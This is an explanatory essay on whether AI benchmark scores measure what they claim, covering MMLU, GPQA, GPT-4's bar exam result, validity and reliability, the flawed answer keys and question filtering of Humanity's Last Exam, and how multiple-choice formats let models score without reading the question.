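# The validity of AI benchmarks: exam scores, multiple-choice formats and training towards the test

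## What does a benchmark score claim, and when is the claim valid?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers consult them, and regulators have begun to rely on them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by European Commission researchers of about 100 critical studies, notes that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

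### How a model gets its score

Many of the best-known benchmarks are knowledge exams, made up of self-contained questions with short, known answers. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of these, MMLU, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The questions come from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each prompt has a line introducing multiple-choice questions on a subject, then up to five solved examples, the new question and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and the most probable letter counts as its answer, so the model never has to write a sentence. The score is the percentage of questions on which that letter matches the answer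 key.

Guessing gives an average score of 25% on such a test. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model that Hendrycks and colleagues tried, scored 43.9%. They estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by making educated guesses where exam statistics were missing.

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a harder exam in biology, physics and chemistry. Its "diamond" subset has 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly and that at most one in three non-experts got right. For its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, the model-testing company Vals AI prompts each model to reason step by step and finish with a set phrase naming one letter. A script searches the reply for that phrase and scores only the letter, not the reasoning. On September 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score, 95.45%, equivalent to 189 of the 198 questions. Vals AI no longer runs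 the test on new models because it is saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the test to tell them apart.

How a test is set up can change a model's score substantially. Vals AI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 86.62% on the 198 GPQA diamond questions, while Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a UK government library of test code, lists it at 65.2%. The gap is most likely due to different settings for how much the model reasons before it answers, but Gemini 3 Pro's scores from the same two sources are within about 1.5 percentage points of each other. So a score describes a model together with a prompt, settings and a marking script, and readers need to know all of them to compare two scores. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, publishes its settings and task definitions.

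### From right answers to a lawyer's week

Anyone who buys a model because of its benchmark score makes three linked inferences. From the model's correct answers, they infer that it has the underlying ability. From that, they infer that it can do the tasks that require this ability, and therefore that it is worth paying for. Law is a good example because of one famous score.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for US lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Suppose a small law firm reads this and considers using the model to do its employment lawyer's work. In a given week, she interviews a client who has lost his job, works out what happened from the employer's records, researches a point on which the state's courts have never ruled, and negotiates a settlement.

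The inference from exam answers to legal ability is already shaky. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* traces the model's 90th-percentile ranking to a comparison with the February sittings of the Illinois exam, where most candidates are repeat takers who failed in July. Among first-time candidates, the same score is at about the 62nd percentile. Among people who passed, it is at about the 45th or 48th (the paper gives both figures), with multiple choice at about the 69th and essays at about the 15th. The essay percentile is the most relevant one for a firm that wants written legal analysis.

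What a score shows also depends on how the model arrived at its answers. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a newsletter article published around GPT-4's launch, reports that the model solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 on a coding-contest site, but none of ten recent easy ones. This is strong evidence of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. The article concedes that the bar exam GPT-4 took was probably a new one. But, as the article also argues, a model that has read a vast number of near-identical questions can succeed with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs, so the same mark is weaker evidence of understanding.

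Even if a model's exam score shows legal ability, it may not show that the model can do a lawyer's actual tasks. The exam covers general legal principles and not the law of any particular state. *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* (Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman) lists tasks that a two-day written exam cannot test: counselling clients, investigating facts, researching novel issues and negotiating with adversaries. These are more or less the tasks that fill the employment lawyer's week. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which owns the exam, has moved towards lawyers' actual work by building a new version around a multi-year, nationwide analysis of the knowledge and skills that lawyers need in their first three years (NCBE, 2026).

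A model that drafts good settlement letters may still save the firm little or no money, if the lawyer spends as long checking each letter as she would have spent writing it, or if letters take up only an hour of her week. AI Snake Oil makes a similar point about programming. Microsoft reported that users of its coding assistant kept 40% of their code exactly as the AI had generated it, but if that 40% is routine code which programmers would otherwise copy and paste, the gain is negligible.

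The same problem arises when people take exams. Researchers in Nevada compared new lawyers' bar exam scores with surveys of how well they performed in practice. The scores bore little relationship to job performance, according to UC Law SF, the San Francisco law school of one of the researchers. Nearly half of those who failed at the first attempt did as well as, or better than, those who passed. The study could only rate people who went on to practise, which excludes the weakest candidates and tends to reduce any correlation. Even so, the result weakens the case for using a bar score to predict job performance, whether for a person or a model.

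### Validity and reliability

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) explains that AI benchmarks need the idea because "reasoning" and "legal ability" can't be measured directly, as length can with a ruler. A benchmark author has to define the ability and then choose tasks to represent it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a broad notion to a dataset, which leaves no definition to check the dataset against.

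*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a test score forecasts performance on something outside the test. The Nevada study examined the predictive validity of the bar exam. Buyers often care most about this property, and it does not strictly require construct validity. If models that do well on a physics exam also tend to write good contracts, perhaps because more computing power and better data improved both skills, then the physics score can help predict how well a model drafts contracts, even though the exam contains no law. This works only as long as the same cause improves both skills. If a developer trained a model on physics questions alone, its score would no longer be a good guide to its contract drafting.

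A benchmark's label is a poor guide to what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. If a benchmark measures what its label says, its ranking should resemble those from other benchmarks with the same label. The accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, produced a ranking closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks, so it may measure reasoning instead. The paper acknowledges that this method can't show why two benchmarks with the same label disagree. Either could be faulty, or each could measure a different but legitimate sense of the label.

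*Reliability*, a separate matter, is whether a repeated test gives the same score. A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, shows how an average can hide this. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of problems about reading simple tables and a set about spotting invalid arguments, but their answers to individual table questions were more consistent from run to run than their answers to individual argument questions.

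NIST also distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The difference matters most when the benchmark is small. For a proportion *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, the usual standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Inspect Evals recorded 71.7% correct on 198 questions for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about six points either way. Three models at the top of the Vals AI table are within 0.75 percentage points of one another, a difference of one or two questions.

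Better statistics cannot make a benchmark valid if it tests the wrong thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls reliability "necessary but insufficient". A benchmark can return the same score every time while its tasks leave out much of the ability in question. For example, a bar exam that involves no clients does not test how well a model works with them, even if the exam is run many times.

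### The dispute over "general" benchmarks

Benchmarks in computing began as a way to help customers choose a machine. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe how a firm in the 1960s reported the performance of rival computers on prototype tasks. Speech recognition and machine translation adopted shared tests in the 1980s, and these tests also represented work that people wanted done. Raji and colleagues object to later benchmarks that researchers presented as measures of vision or language understanding in general. The current debate usually starts from their paper, and later reviews use its definition of "benchmark".

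"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" takes its title from a Sesame Street book. Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world, but he finds arbitrary rooms, including one for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that GLUE, a set of English-language tasks from 2018, likewise presents an arbitrary collection as a general one. GLUE's creators informally surveyed colleagues, received 30 proposals, and cut them to eight or nine, partly for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward file formats. A high score showed that a model could do those tasks, but not that it understood language in general. Raji and colleagues think no finite dataset could show that, so adding more tasks would not help. They recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, along with other methods such as error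 analysis.

MMLU, which appeared the year before, looks like the remedy they rejected, since it was broader than GLUE, with 57 subjects. But their argument proves less than they wanted. No sample contains the whole population, and opinion pollsters manage well enough with properly drawn samples. Their criticism of how the tasks were selected is the damaging part, because nobody had defined the population of language tasks from which GLUE's were supposed to come, so nobody could say how far a score on them should generalise.

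In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how common this is. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. A small language model cut the set to 522, and 29 experts reviewed those by hand and kept 445. One expert per article then completed a questionnaire about the phenomenon under test, the task, the metric and the authors' claims.

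Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested, and 53.4% gave evidence for the benchmark's construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so most of the rankings came with no indication of whether the gaps could be chance. The review counts 31.2% as making a comparison to a more realistic setting, but most of these were counted because the coders judged the benchmark itself realistic. Only 23 entries in the coding data, about one in twenty, compared benchmark results with results from a setting closer to real use.

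The figures are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Two experts independently coded 46 randomly chosen articles and agreed only about 54% of the time on whether an article defined its phenomenon. Coin tosses would agree half the time on such a yes-or-no question. Agreement on whether an article addressed validity was no higher. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and the keyword search would have missed MMLU, whose title and abstract contain neither "benchmark" nor "language model".

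A test is not invalid just because its author did not report validating it, so *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far when it concludes from this sort of evidence that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. Bean and colleagues are more careful in their worked example, GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. They call it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but object when readers treat the score as a measure of "logical reasoning". Validity depends on how a score is interpreted, so the same benchmark can support a narrow interpretation without supporting a broader one.

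### Training and the test

What a score means also depends on how the model acquired its skill. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict each next word in existing text, so it includes exam questions only where they appear in that text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. When the grader is an automatic check, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Questions with known answers suit this kind of training very well because grading only requires comparing the model's answer with the key. Exam questions are therefore convenient for training as well as testing.

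Three main problems can weaken the inference from benchmark scores to useful work. First, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks, and even the hardest knowledge exams, such as Humanity's Last Exam, consist of short questions that few people are paid to answer. Second, multiple-choice questions reward choosing an answer, while most work requires producing one; 18.5% of the reviewed benchmarks used only multiple choice. Third, when developers train towards the test, using reinforcement learning to target the benchmark or close imitations of it, the score rises faster than the ability it is supposed to measure.

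## What does Humanity's Last Exam measure?

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. MMLU was close to saturated by then, with leading models scoring above 90%. The first version of the paper that introduced HLE, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes 3,000 questions. The public exam has 2,500 after corrections and removals. Most of the details below come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which the two organisations and their contributors published in *Nature*.

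### How the organisers built the exam

Nearly 1,000 people wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. Contributors had to supply a short answer that software could check, a worked solution, and their name and affiliation. Questions had to be original, unambiguous and hard to answer quickly with a web search. The rules excluded open-ended questions and matters of opinion, but allowed trivia on very narrow subjects, including historical details and local customs.

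The submission site tested each question on several leading models before sending it to reviewers: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. A question with a free-form answer went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. When a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding more options. The site logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers.

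The reviewers had graduate degrees in the fields they judged. In the first round, one to three of them graded each question against a rubric and suggested improvements. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers approved the questions they thought good enough. About 6,000 candidate questions remained at this stage. The organisers drew the public exam from these, along with a private test they keep to detect models that do well only on the public questions.

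In a later revision of the original paper, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain that reviewers did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Many graduate-level problems take far longer, so the exam relied heavily on the contributors being right.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the finished exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, the humanities and social sciences 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4% and other subjects 9%. About 14% of the questions include an image. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another shows a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone and asks for a translation. Multiple-choice questions, each with at least five options, are 24% of the total, and the rest need a short free-form answer.

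The prompt instructs the model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence level from 0% to 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the answer with the key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. It is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. The explanation earns no marks, so a model gets full credit for a correct answer reached through bad reasoning and none for a well-reasoned answer that conflicts with a wrong key.

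### The effect of removing questions that models can answer

The model check made low scores certain at the start. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on an exam whose questions were chosen partly because GPT-4o had failed them. It scored above zero because models answer inconsistently. A model that gets a question right three times in ten has a 70% chance of failing it in the check, which lets the question through, and then a 30% chance of answering it correctly in the exam. The organisers accept that the low scores are partly by design and warn that small changes close to zero are poor evidence of progress.

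Fewer than one in five of the logged attempts led to a submission, which suggests that the models could answer many of the questions that experts tried on them. Those correct answers do not count towards the score, so GPT-4o's 2.7% is not an estimate of how much expert knowledge it had.

The check also concentrates errors. Take 1,000 submitted questions, of which 5% have a wrong answer key. That gives 950 sound questions and 50 faulty ones. If the models solve 80% of the sound questions, the check removes 760 and leaves 190. The models "fail" all 50 faulty questions, because a correct answer does not match a wrong key. The surviving set has 240 questions, and 50 of them, about 21%, are faulty. In general, if a share *f* of submissions is faulty and models solve a share *s* of the sound ones, the faulty share of the survivors is

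*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)).

The share of faulty questions rises as the models improve. If they solve 90% of the sound questions, that share reaches about 34%, even though the contributors are no more careless than before.

This calculation assumes that models fail every faulty question, but a model will sometimes make the same mistake as the contributor, or guess the wrong option that the key marks as right, in which case the check removes the question. Expert review afterwards further lowers the share of faulty questions. If reviewers caught half of the faulty questions in the example and rejected none of the sound ones, 25 of the remaining 215 would be faulty, or about 12%. Reviewers had a five-minute limit on checking solutions, so it is hard to know how many they caught.

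Writers of exams for people also drop questions that everybody can answer. But they can suspect an error in the answer key when their strongest candidates get a question "wrong" and weaker ones get it right. The HLE organisers had no such signal, because they kept only questions that all or nearly all the models failed.

A question can also pass the check because its subject is obscure. Models learn best what many documents repeat, so they are more likely to miss a fact from one old anatomy paper than to fail at a difficult but standard piece of reasoning. The exam therefore mixes problems that need long chains of deduction with questions about facts that very few people have written down, and readers can't tell from a single score which kind a model has got better at.

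The exam also exaggerates the overconfidence of the models used to screen its questions. The organisers compare each model's stated confidence with how often it is right, and report the typical gap as a calibration error. GPT-4o's was 89%, and Scale AI describes the models as systematically overconfident. But even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen because it had failed them. If it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers and gets about 90 right, the screening removes those questions and keeps the ten or so it missed, all with a stated confidence of 90%. Some of the early overconfidence was surely real, but the figures for later models are better evidence of it.

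### How many of the answers are wrong?

FutureHouse, which develops AI agents that search scientific literature, conducted the best-known outside audit. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse examined 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using its literature agent, Crow, and independent subject experts. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had vetted, called HLE Bio/Chem Gold, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

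The organisers replied in the *Nature* paper with lower figures. Before the release, they had recruited students from leading US universities to solve sample questions in full, in two rounds of 200 (the earlier paper gives 300). They used the first round to find common faults and fix similar questions. They estimate from this process that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. A separate review they commissioned for biology, chemistry and health found about 18% disagreement. That figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, and the organisers think this explains most of the gap between their result and FutureHouse's.

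They have a point about single reviewers. In several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the question, and the others had missed it. They also argue that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders will not find in the literature. For those questions, a conflict with published papers doesn't prove the key wrong, but nobody outside the contributor's laboratory can show that it is right, which weakens this defence. Third, they argue that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, whereas outside reviewers looked for proof of an answer. That argument cannot apply to the free-form questions, which are three-quarters of the exam.

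FutureHouse's estimate of 30% covers only two subjects, in which errors are probably more common than elsewhere, so applying it to the whole exam would be a mistake. But even the organisers' estimate of 15.4% amounts to about 385 disputed questions out of 2,500.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and its Qwen model group, checked all 2,500 of the exam's questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, which helped to reveal questions where the models' answers differed strongly from the answer key. Internal experts then decided which questions to accept, and only 668 passed as released. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and the internal experts settled on a final version, which produced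 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

More of the exam is sound than the 27% these numbers might suggest. The team's list of 19 types of defect includes ten that concern the worked solution, which plays no part in the scoring, and others as minor as a notation error. The team also repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and as a precaution put questions from fields that are harder to check in the uncertain group. The change in scores is a better guide. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original statement or answer had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up roughly a quarter of the questions that the team compared. This rough estimate is in the same range as the audits.

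The team that produced the repaired version used models' answers as supporting evidence when it corrected the questions, so the new answer keys may lean slightly towards models' existing answers. Experts had the final decision, which limits this bias but may not remove it.

### Scores from January 2025 to late 2026

The organisers tested the early models with a prompt and a judge, and do not mention any search or coding tools. They list models released after the exam separately, because their developers could have seen the questions. Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of May 1, 2026, without stating whether the models could use tools.

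| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | *Nature* paper |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | *Nature* paper |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | *Nature* paper |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | *Nature* paper |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | Wikiwand |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | Wikiwand |

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Four months after that date, the best model on Scale AI's table was still slightly below 50%, though scores had risen steeply from under 3%. Part of the first jump occurred because the questions had been filtered against earlier models, not against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. The filtering cannot explain the rise from about 25% to 46%, because neither score comes from a model used in it. Better models, more time spent reasoning and exposure to the public questions could all have contributed.

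The disputed answers limit how high a model can score on the exam. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and a model never matches a wrong key, its highest possible score is about 85%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 46.4% would then mean that it solved about 55% of the questions with correct keys. A score well above 85% would mean either that the estimate of errors is too high or that the model has memorised the key, because it would have to reproduce answers that experts reject.

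For the same reason, small gaps between the top scores are weak evidence of which model is better. GPT-5.4 Pro trailed Gemini by about two percentage points, or 53 questions. With 2,500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about two points either way, and the number of disputed answers is several times larger than the gap. Wrong answer keys tend to lower the scores of all strong models, so they distort the ranking less than the scores themselves, but they can easily reverse the order of two models this close.

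Access to web search matters even more. The organisers tried to remove questions whose answers were easy to find online. They ran the exam on models with search, mainly versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar, and flagged any question that a model answered correctly with search but not without it. People then checked the flagged questions and deleted those that a simple search would answer. Scores were much the same after the deletions. This was a reasonable test of quick lookups by the models of the time, but a current agent can read dozens of papers before it answers.

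A model with a browser may also be able to find the exam itself, because the questions and answers are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. A final score doesn't show whether the model looked up scientific papers, which is a legitimate part of expert work, or copied the exam's answers. To interpret a score obtained with search, readers need to know whether the tester blocked copies of the exam or checked which pages the model opened. Such scores should be listed separately from those of models tested without search.

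When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, relaunched its overall index on October 27, 2026, it replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The table of May 2026 does not cover models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which took the top two places in the relaunched index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original exam among its "legacy" tests and describes the new set as 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions, with free-form answers, one attempt and no tools. The equal split gives knowledge and reasoning fixed weights, which the original never did. All 1,000 questions are public, so the risk of contamination remains. HLE-Diamond counts for only a tenth of the index, so Opus 5.5's overall score of 58 is very weak evidence of how it would do on the exam.

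The organisers have also launched their own successor, HLE-Rolling, which according to Wikiwand they update regularly with corrections and new questions. Because the original, its text-only subset, the repaired version, HLE-Diamond and HLE-Rolling are all in use, a reader needs to know which version and settings produced a score "on HLE".

### Why the same answer means less from a model

A person who knows how many tendons the bone in the hummingbird question supports has probably dissected birds, or worked closely with someone who has. She can prepare a specimen, read a badly labelled anatomical drawing, and tell which published claims her colleagues would doubt. The exam tests none of these skills, but an employer could reasonably infer them from her answer, because people rarely learn such a fact without training in the field.

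A language model can learn the fact from a sentence in its training text. It may also have learned the related skills, from other text or from later training, but the correct answer is much weaker evidence of those skills in a model than in a person. Exams for people can be short and artificial because people usually develop knowledge and practical skill together, though the Nevada bar exam results suggest that even this link can be weaker than examiners suppose. Finding out whether the two also go together across models requires tests of actual work.

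Tung Nguyen, a Texas A&M computer scientist who contributed to the exam, is quoted in Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* warning that it is tempting to see human-level understanding in high scores on human tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Google DeepMind benchmark, gives this warning some support. The benchmark has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related variants.

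There is no need to check whether a professor of category theory can count mugs, but it is apparently worth checking with a model. The result is limited as evidence about office work, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception and the researchers chose prompts partly for how surprising a failure would be. It still shows that a model's success on hard questions does not guarantee success on easy ones, as it more or less would for a person.

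The comparison with people can also be unfair to the models. No one is an expert in a hundred subjects, and a mathematician presumably could not answer the question about the Palmyrene inscription. A model that answers 46% of the questions correctly almost certainly knows more of this material than any one person. The natural human benchmark would be a panel of specialists, each answering questions in their own field, but the organisers report no such trial. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning by models, puts the average accuracy of human experts above 90%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the audits, because experts who disagree with 15.4% of the answer keys could not score 90% by giving the answers they believe.

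### What the organisers claim, and the case for the exam

The organisers claim less than the exam's name implies. The abstract of the first version called it the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. The *Nature* version dropped that phrase and changed the title. In *Humanity’s Last Exam in Nature*, published by Economist Writing Every Day, a contributor describes the new title as "more generic". The organisers write in the discussion that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". They hope the exam will speed up a move to benchmarks for open-ended work. Phan and colleagues also called it "far from the last benchmark" for AI. Buyers who treat an HLE score as a measure of usefulness at work are assuming more than the organisers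 have claimed.

The exam has strengths as a measure of expert academic knowledge. Specialists wrote the questions, which cover subjects that most benchmarks ignore. Three-quarters of the questions offer no answer options, which leaves much less room for lucky guesses and the shortcuts that multiple-choice tests allow. Scores also still differ widely between models. In May 2026, they ranged on Scale AI's table from 4.4% for Amazon's Nova Pro to 46.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a gap too large to be explained by any plausible number of faulty answer keys. A difference of 40 points is relevant to a chemist choosing a model to consult about unusual reaction mechanisms.

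For a chemist, a model's chemistry score would be more relevant than its overall score, in which mathematics has nearly six times the weight of chemistry. A model that scored 60% in mathematics and 20% in everything else would get about 36% overall, the same as a model that scored 36% in every subject, but the second would be much more useful to the chemist. Chemistry has only about 175 questions, so a score of 36% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, before any allowance for disputed answers.

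## How does the multiple-choice format change what a score means?

Every question in MMLU and GPQA comes with answer options, but only a quarter of those in Humanity's Last Exam do. People rarely ask for help in that form. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a study of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple-choice questions. A lawyer who asks a model what her client could claim does not give it four options, one of them correct. She needs to know how far an exam score would fall if the model had to write the answers itself, and whether the top-scoring model would still rank first.

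### Producing an answer and picking one

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe the difference formally. Let *Q* be a question and *A*<sub>Q</sub> the set of all its correct answers, in every acceptable wording. In a free-form test, the model receives only *Q* and writes a response *R*, which is correct if it belongs to *A*<sub>Q</sub>. Marking can be laborious because there may be hundreds of ways to word a correct answer.

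In a multiple-choice test, the model receives the question *Q* with one correct answer, *a*, and several wrong ones, called distractors. It gets the mark only if it returns *a*. The format is popular because a simple script can check this. But the model only has to tell *a* apart from a few distractors, rather than come up with a correct answer itself, and it can use any difference between them, including one unrelated to the question.

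One question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Nine of the options end in the unit J/K and the tenth is a bare "0", so a program using no physics could get the mark by picking the only option that lacks a unit. When asked the question without the options, Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's own gain, about 2.9 J/K. When given the options, it made the same calculation and chose 3.2 J/K as the closest.

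Chandak and colleagues distinguish both tasks from verification, deciding whether a single proposed answer is correct. A perfect verifier could pass any multiple-choice test by checking the options one at a time. But a model that chooses well may still verify poorly, because when choosing it can rely on one of the options being right, a guarantee that a lawyer checking a draft contract does not have.

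### What a model can score without the question

Choice-only accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions a model answers correctly when it is shown the options but not the question. To measure it, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone. They trained it on a benchmark's own training questions where these existed, and otherwise on half of the test, then measured its accuracy on questions not used in training.

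The last column of the table puts the results on a common scale, where random guessing gives 0% and a perfect score gives 100%. The formula, which Raman and colleagues use for their own choice-only tests, is (*kA* − 1)/(*k* − 1), where *A* is the accuracy and *k* is the number of options.

| Benchmark | Chance | Choice-only accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
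| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

The TruthfulQA result is awkward because version 2 was meant to fix a flaw in the original. Two researchers had shown that picking the odd one out scored well, so the test's creators cut the options to one right and one wrong answer. GoldenSwag, another repaired test, was also leakier than its predecessor under this kind of training, at 93% against 87%.

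Machine-written options made it easier to guess the answer without reading the question. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten. Chance fell to 10%, but a classifier that sees only the options scored 41%, slightly more than the 39% it scores on ordinary four-option questions. The likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new distractors but not the correct answers, and a classifier can learn to tell them apart. In one biology question, the correct option lists six parts of a cell and most of the others list three. If the classifier could spot all six added distractors, it would be left with an ordinary four-option question and should score about 39%, which is close to its actual score.

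YourBench is a tool with which a language model writes questions and all their answer options from a document. On its imitation of MMLU, choice-only accuracy, measured by showing a model the options without the question, was 61%. A difference in authorship between true and false options cannot explain this score, because a language model wrote both. A model probably also words true options differently from false ones.

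These figures do not mean that 41% of a model's marks on MMLU-Pro are undeserved. Chandak and colleagues trained their classifier to find such cues, and the same Qwen model scored only 23% when they prompted it with the options alone, without that training. A model that also sees the question may not need the cues, and a strong one would presumably answer many of the guessable questions correctly without them.

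Models can also use real knowledge to answer correctly without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models, including GPT-5, only the answer options from three benchmarks and asked them to pick an answer by any strategy. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC. In some, the models used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the question. When models tried to infer the question, their guess matched its meaning 83% of the time if they then answered correctly, and 9% of the time if they answered wrongly.

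A model that sees only the answer options "styrofoam plate", "motor oil", "old medicine" and "soda can" might infer that the question is about recycling and pick the can. It has then used some of the knowledge the question was meant to test. This example comes from *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests. BenchMarker counts a shortcut only when models pick the right option without seeing the question and also fail to reconstruct the question. On TruthfulQA, requiring both conditions reduced the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%.

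The drop from 83% to 6% may be an overcorrection. A reasoning trace is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, and a model that saw the benchmark in training could be remembering the question instead of inferring it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found no reconstruction that matched the original word for word, but they could not rule out leakage. In any case, choice-only accuracy measures how much information the options give away, and a tester has to remove the options to find out how much a particular model gains from them.

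### Marking free-form answers with a second model

Until recently, removing the options meant paying people to mark the answers, except in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where software can check them. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a language model does the marking. Humanity's Last Exam uses a version of it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The tester keeps only questions that are specific enough to answer without options and have a single correct answer, however worded.
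2. The model under test receives the question alone, reasons as long as it likes and marks its final answer.
3. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reference answer and the final answer. It decides only whether the two answers match, not whether either is true. A match must contain everything in the reference but can be more specific, so "Labrador" matches "dog". Numbers must agree to within 1%.
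4. The matcher outputs 1 or 0, and the average is the score.

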